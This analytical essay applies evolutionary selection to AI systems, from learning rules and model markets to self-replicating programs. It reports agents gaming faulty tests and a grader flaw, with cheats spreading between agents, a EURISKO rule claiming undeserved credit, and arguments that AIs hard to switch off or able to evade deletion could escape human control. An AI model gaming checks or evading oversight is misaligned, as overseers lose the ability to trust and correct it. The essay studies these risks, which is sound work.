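Even so, the choices of a single learner can change in the same way as the make-up of a population. The economists Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin proved this in 1997 for a very simple learning rule. An agent cooperates with probability x. After each round it becomes more likely to repeat what it has just done, in proportion to the payoff u, which lies between 0 and 1. After cooperating, it raises x by ηu(1 − x). After defecting, it lowers x by ηux. The number η sets the size of the steps. If cooperation earns u_C on average and defection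 u_D, the average change in x is

x · ηu_C(1 − x) − (1 − x) · ηu_D x = ηx(1 − x)(u_C − u_D).

This is the replicator equation for two types, with payoffs in place of growth rates.

The replicator equation gives only the average change. A learner stays close to it only if its steps are very small, and only for a limited time. With large steps, chance can decide the outcome. Suppose two such learners play the cap game with all payoffs divided by 3, starting at x = 1/2 with η = 3/4. Each round of mutual cooperation then halves both agents' probability of defecting. The probability that they cooperate in every round forever is (1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × …)², or about 8 per cent, although under the replicator equation cooperation dies out. Even a learner with small steps eventually settles on one action, whereas in some games the replicator equation's solutions cycle forever.

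Other learning rules match the equation less well. If x depends on a single parameter through an S-shaped logistic curve, and the agent adjusts that parameter up the slope of its average payoff, then x changes at a rate proportional to x²(1 − x)²(u_C − u_D). The direction is the same, but an action that the agent takes 1 per cent of the time recovers about a hundred times more slowly than under the equation. In a large neural network, one parameter also affects behaviour in many situations, so an equation for a single choice describes very little of what the network learns.

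### Developers and users as selectors

AI models on the market form a population. Hendrycks compares them to web browsers, where Chrome's features won users, rivals copied those features, and Microsoft gave up Internet Explorer. Firms copy code, training data, parameters and ideas. Developers decide which models to build on, and customers decide which ones to pay for. The scarce resources are customers' money and the processors needed to train and run the models. Free model files are not scarce, because downloading one leaves it available to everyone else.

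All three of Lewontin's conditions hold here, but a new model can descend from several lines at once. Boudry and Friederich point out that this happens because firms borrow freely from competitors. If a rival copies the one feature that made a product successful, the rest of the product's design does not spread with it.

In Willis and colleagues' experiment, 512 simulated users copied the models and instructions of higher scorers, which resembles this process. However, the users could choose only from a fixed set of strategies, while a real developer who saw cooperation collapse could change the product.

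### Habits that spread between agents

An agent can also adopt another agent's behaviour without any change to the model behind either one. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this with programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. Agents were told not to write code to fit the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent therefore failed the faulty test or reported it, while a cheating agent wrote code that produced the wrong answer.

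In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest work. Among the remaining agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Where the honest agents stayed silent, cheating reached 30 per cent within a few rounds, and where they posted warnings it reached 12 per cent. On a different programming problem, none of the 3,055 submissions in the networks was a cheat.

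As cheating spreads, more cheats have cheating neighbours, so the gap between 44 and 2 per cent could partly reflect something neighbours share other than copying. Experiments that varied only the record of other agents' work give stronger evidence of copying. Adding one cheat marked "accepted" to that record raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9 to 86 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

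The agents copied each other's methods but wrote their own code. In many of the experiments, an automatic check accepted or rejected the work, and each agent decided whether to follow the example. Agents were limited in how much of the others' work they could see and how many submissions they could make. A method could spread without succeeding, even though this process looks like selection. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. A behaviour that spreads through exposure alone is more like an infection than a trait that spreads because it succeeds.

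Inheritance was also weak. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents cheated on a new problem 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had started with an empty record. Most of this difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with the first agent's notes but not its conversation, and the figures were then 39 and 32 per cent.

A similar episode occurred at Google DeepMind, though no one had planted the cheat. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) reports that 100 agents were working on 71 open mathematical problems and had solved 37 when one found a flaw in the automatic grader. The trick spread through a shared library, and within 27 minutes the agents had "solved" the other 34. Constantin (2026) reports in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* that 14 per cent of the agents cheated and about a quarter raised the alarm. Agents could copy the trick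 without using anything up, but they ran out of unsolved problems to use it on.

### Programs that copy themselves

Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, comes much closer to evolution in nature. Its programs contain instructions for copying themselves. They share a fixed block of memory and take turns on the processor. Random changes to the code provide variation, and when memory fills up, the system deletes mainly the oldest programs. The programs that copy themselves fastest and survive longest become common without anyone scoring them.

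Ray began with a program of 80 instructions. Parasites of about 45 instructions soon evolved, which had lost their copying code and ran a neighbour's instead. Running the code took nothing from the host, because instructions are a non-rival good, but the parasites competed with their hosts for memory. Other programs then evolved that captured the processor time of any parasite using their code. Some of their descendants could copy themselves only when surrounded by similar programs, and even shorter cheats invaded these groups. Boudry notes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that digital evolution of this kind has also produced deception and arms races.

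In 2024, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues showed that such a system doesn't need to start with a replicator. They filled a fixed number of slots with random code, then repeatedly joined two pieces, ran them as one program that could rewrite itself, and separated them. Self-copying programs often appeared and took over the slots.

These systems are the best case for applying evolutionary theory to software. Programs vary, copies inherit the variations, and no outsider chooses between the programs. Total memory is fixed, and memory used by one program is unavailable to others, so models of selection under a population cap apply almost directly.

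Useful software rarely works this way. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents and uses a language model to write altered versions of them. Boudry points out that human designers supply the tests, such as fixing bugs, that largely decide which versions have successors. Computer viruses copy themselves without permission, but Boudry and Friederich observe that most have no source of new variation, so selection cannot gradually improve them.

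### Planned changes and exact copies

In nature, new variation comes mostly from small, undirected changes. DNA copying makes about one error per 100,000 letters before repair, and far fewer afterwards. Software can make exact copies, so variation usually depends on someone changing the code. Engineers can replace a whole component at once and have some idea of what the change will do.

Software can also pass on what it has learned. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry ask when AI systems could begin to evolve in Darwin's sense. According to a summary by the Hungarian research network HUN-REN, such systems could inherit traits their predecessors acquired, so they would not have to wait for a lucky mutation.

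An owner can even change an agent's goal while it is running. The Price equation, a general description of evolutionary change, shows how this affects a population. Let z be 1 for a cooperator and 0 for a defector, w the number of copies an agent leaves, and Δz the difference between an agent and its copies. With bars for averages, the share of cooperators changes by

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄.

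The first term measures selection and is positive when cooperators leave more copies than average. The second measures change between an agent and its copies, which many models of selection assume to be zero.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 agents cooperate. Over a week, each cooperator leaves 1 copy and each defector leaves 1.1 on average. Selection alone lowers the cooperators' share from 10 to 9.2 per cent. But if a firm that owns 200 of the defectors sends out an update that makes their copies cooperate, the share rises to 29.4 per cent. A model that left out the update would wrongly predict a fall.

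An animal can imitate the signals of a cooperative species without being cooperative, but a program that reads its partner's code is harder to fool, as long as the partner really runs that code. Programs can also exploit code they can read, as Tierra's parasites did.

### Hamilton's rule and identical code

The biologist W. D. Hamilton explained in the 1960s why animals make sacrifices for their relatives. A gene for helping spreads if

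rb > c,

where c is the cost to the helper, b the benefit to the recipient and r their relatedness, which is 1/2 for full siblings.

Relatedness, r, measures how much being a helper raises an agent's chance of meeting another helper. If helpers meet other helpers with probability p, and non-helpers meet helpers with probability q, then helpers earn pb − c on average and non-helpers earn qb. Helpers do better if (p − q)b > c, so r is p − q. In the cap game, where c is 1 and b is 2, helpers spread if r is above 1/2.

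Selection favours helping among exact copies only if they tend to meet one another or can direct their help to one another. Suppose 99 per cent of the agents in a well-mixed population run the same helpful program. Helpers and non-helpers both meet a helper 99 per cent of the time, so r is 0 rather than 1, even though the helpers are identical, and their share of the population falls.

Two copies of the same program can have conflicting interests if they work for different owners. Suppose rival shops use the same pricing program, and each copy has the goal of raising its own shop's profit. If one copy gives up $1 so that the other gains $2, its owner is $1 poorer and has a reason to replace it. If one person owned both shops, the copies would have a shared interest, because the owner would benefit whenever one shop's help gained the other more than it cost.

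Hendrycks expects kinship to lead AIs to favour one another over people, since they resemble one another far more than they resemble us. The text states Hamilton's condition backwards, requiring the ratio of cost to benefit to exceed relatedness, but the conclusion depends only on humans and AIs having low relatedness. A bigger problem is that shared code matters for selection only if helping another copy leads to more copies. As long as owners decide how many copies to run, an agent that helps a copy run by a competitor may be replaced.

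### Machines that mimic people

Designers can make cooperators meet other cooperators without relying on kinship. *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (Hintze and Adami, 2024) simulates a population of players, who stand for humans, and replaces some of the other members of each player's group with AI agents. Each group plays a public goods game with multiplier m, and selection acts on the players' probability of contributing one unit. In a group of five, a player gains by contributing only if m is at least 5.

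Hintze and Adami compare three policies for the AI agents:

- If the agents must always contribute, the pot grows, but a player's own contribution brings no more than before. The threshold stays at 5.
- If players can set the agents' behaviour, they evolve to make the agents contribute while holding back themselves. The threshold again stays at 5.
- If the agents mimic the player, the threshold falls.

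Let a player have k partners, a fraction ρ of which are mimics. When the player contributes one unit, the mimics add ρk units. The player's share of the result is m(1 + ρk)/(k + 1), which covers the cost of 1 if

m ≥ (k + 1)/(1 + ρk).

With four partners, the threshold is 2.5 if a quarter of them are mimics and 1.67 if half are. The fraction of mimics, ρ, works like relatedness in Hamilton's rule because it makes contributors more likely to be grouped with other contributors. This also explains why unconditional helpfulness fails to spread, since defectors benefit from it just as much as contributors do.

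The model's assumptions favor mimicry. The agents' payoffs do not affect their survival, so someone else has to supply what they contribute. They also copy one central player, whose inclination they know in advance. In a group with several people, they would have to choose whom to copy. The players are also simulated, and real people may respond differently.

### How property rules change the winners

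In *Comparative Ecology*, Miller and Drexler (1988) propose that a designer could make evolving programs cooperate without controlling each one, by choosing the rules under which they compete. They look for the evolutionarily stable strategy in each system, which is a behaviour that rare newcomers cannot displace once it is common.

| System | What spreads | Source of variation | Measure of success | Behaviour that wins |
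|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nature | Genes | Mostly random mutation | Food and energy, which others can seize | Attack and defence |
| Axelrod's tournament | Strategies | Programmers' ideas | Points | Never defecting first, but retaliating |
| EURISKO | Rules of thumb | Rules that rewrite other rules | Ratings that the rules give one another | Claiming undeserved credit |
| Idealised market | Programs and methods | Design and planning | Money that nobody can steal or forge | Producing useful things and checking purchases |

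In Axelrod's simulated population, defectors could flourish for a while if there were many unconditional cooperators to exploit. As those cooperators disappeared, the defectors did too, and Tit for Tat took over. Miller and Drexler conclude that most moves would be cooperative in any such tournament that stayed open to new entries. That may be too confident, since unconditional cooperators do just as well as Tit for Tat when there are no defectors, and if enough unconditional cooperators accumulate, defectors can return.

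EURISKO was a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat in which rules of thumb created and rated other rules. Highly rated rules received more processor time. One rule reached the highest possible rating by listing itself as a creator of whatever the other rules rated as interesting. Lenat made some rules unchangeable to prevent this, but that also stopped part of the system from improving.

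Miller and Drexler propose charging the rules for processor time in a currency they cannot create. Suppose ten rules give high ratings and payments only to one another, and together they hold 100 units and owe 5 units a round for processor time. They run out of money after 20 rounds, whatever their ratings. To survive, they need income from someone outside the group who values their work.

Software can enforce property rights more strictly than police can, because a program can't steal data it has no way to reach. Making theft impossible would remove the only difference between defectors and cooperators in Requejo and Camacho's models of scarcity. Tierra stops programs from overwriting one another but lets them run each other's code for free. If hosts could charge parasites for running their code, the two would be trading.

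Even in this market, a seller may deliver something worthless, and preventing all such fraud would require a referee that understood every promise. Agents can also free-ride on public goods. Miller and Drexler also warn against giving each program one vote, because somebody would create vast numbers of programs just to vote.

However, they are too optimistic about side effects. They argue that programs need no commons because a market can allocate processor time, memory and bandwidth without causing damage like pollution. That is true only where someone owns and prices everything the agents affect, and the price quotes that worried Kephart and colleagues were free.

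Trade can also evolve in nature, without courts or banks. Phelps and Russell (2015), in *Economic drivers of biological complexity*, describe plants as trading fruit to animals in return for spreading seeds. Female baboons groom mothers in return for time with their infants, and they groom more when there are fewer infants. Animals also defend territories, which resemble property. Miller and Drexler may still be right that secure property makes trade more common.

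### Does selection make AI selfish?

Hendrycks calls an agent selfish if its behaviour spreads its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends this, and argues that competition will reward such behaviour. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told never to break it, so it will sometimes earn more. One that is hard to switch off will tend to last longer. Firms that refuse to use such agents may lose business to firms that do. Even if some developers build unselfish AIs, Hendrycks expects others to build more selfish ones that displace them.

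Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions, but they deny that selfishness follows. People controlled selection in dogs, for example, and made many breeds gentle and obedient by preventing aggressive animals from reproducing. AI is in a similar position as long as people decide which systems to copy and release. Competition need not erode safety either, since airlines became safer while competing for passengers. They add that controlled breeding does not guarantee safety, because people also breed dogs to fight and armies may want lethal AI. They agree with Hendrycks that AIs could become selfish and dangerous if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for resources.

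Much of the disagreement is therefore about how close AI is to escaping human control over its reproduction. Müller and colleagues distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control copying, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without that control. Boudry reports their argument that freely available models already have many uncoordinated selectors, and that selecting for intelligence narrows the intelligence gap that lets people stay in control. Imperfect attempts to delete escaped AIs would also favour those best at evading deletion, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

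Boudry replies that many breeders with different tastes are still breeders, and that defenders have kept computer viruses under control for decades. Boudry also cites chess programs, which have become far stronger than any human without becoming harder to control. This example is less convincing because a chess program can only choose moves on a board.

The dog analogy shows that selfishness does not follow from Lewontin's conditions. Its weakness is that breeders can select only for what they observe. They can see that a dog bites, but Hendrycks warns that an AI may spread because it merely appears useful. In Vaid's experiments, a person had designed the rule for accepting work, yet the rule approved cheats and so helped cheating spread.

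Suppose an owner copies agents in proportion to how often they pass a test. Honest agents pass 60 per cent of the time and cheats pass 90 per cent of the time, so the ratio of cheats to honest agents grows by half each round. If cheats start at 1 per cent of the population, they outnumber honest agents after 12 rounds, even though the owner controls every copy. Unlike a natural environment, the owner can notice the problem and correct the test. Whether human control prevents selfish behaviour therefore depends on whether people detect it before it becomes common.

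The four processes fit Darwinian selection to very different degrees:

| Process | What spreads | Who or what selects | Limiting resource | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on one model | Revised parameters | The training objective | Processor time | Poor, though a simple reinforcement rule follows the replicator equation for a time if its steps are small |
| Developers and users choosing models | Models, code, data and ideas | People and firms | Customers' money and processors | Partial, because selectors plan ahead and borrow across lines |
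| Agents copying behaviour | Methods and habits | Other agents, influenced by automatic checks | Visible examples and chances to act | Partial, because habits fade and can spread without success |
| Self-replicating programs | Whole programs | Differences in survival and copying speed | Memory and processor time | Close, if copies vary and nobody intervenes |
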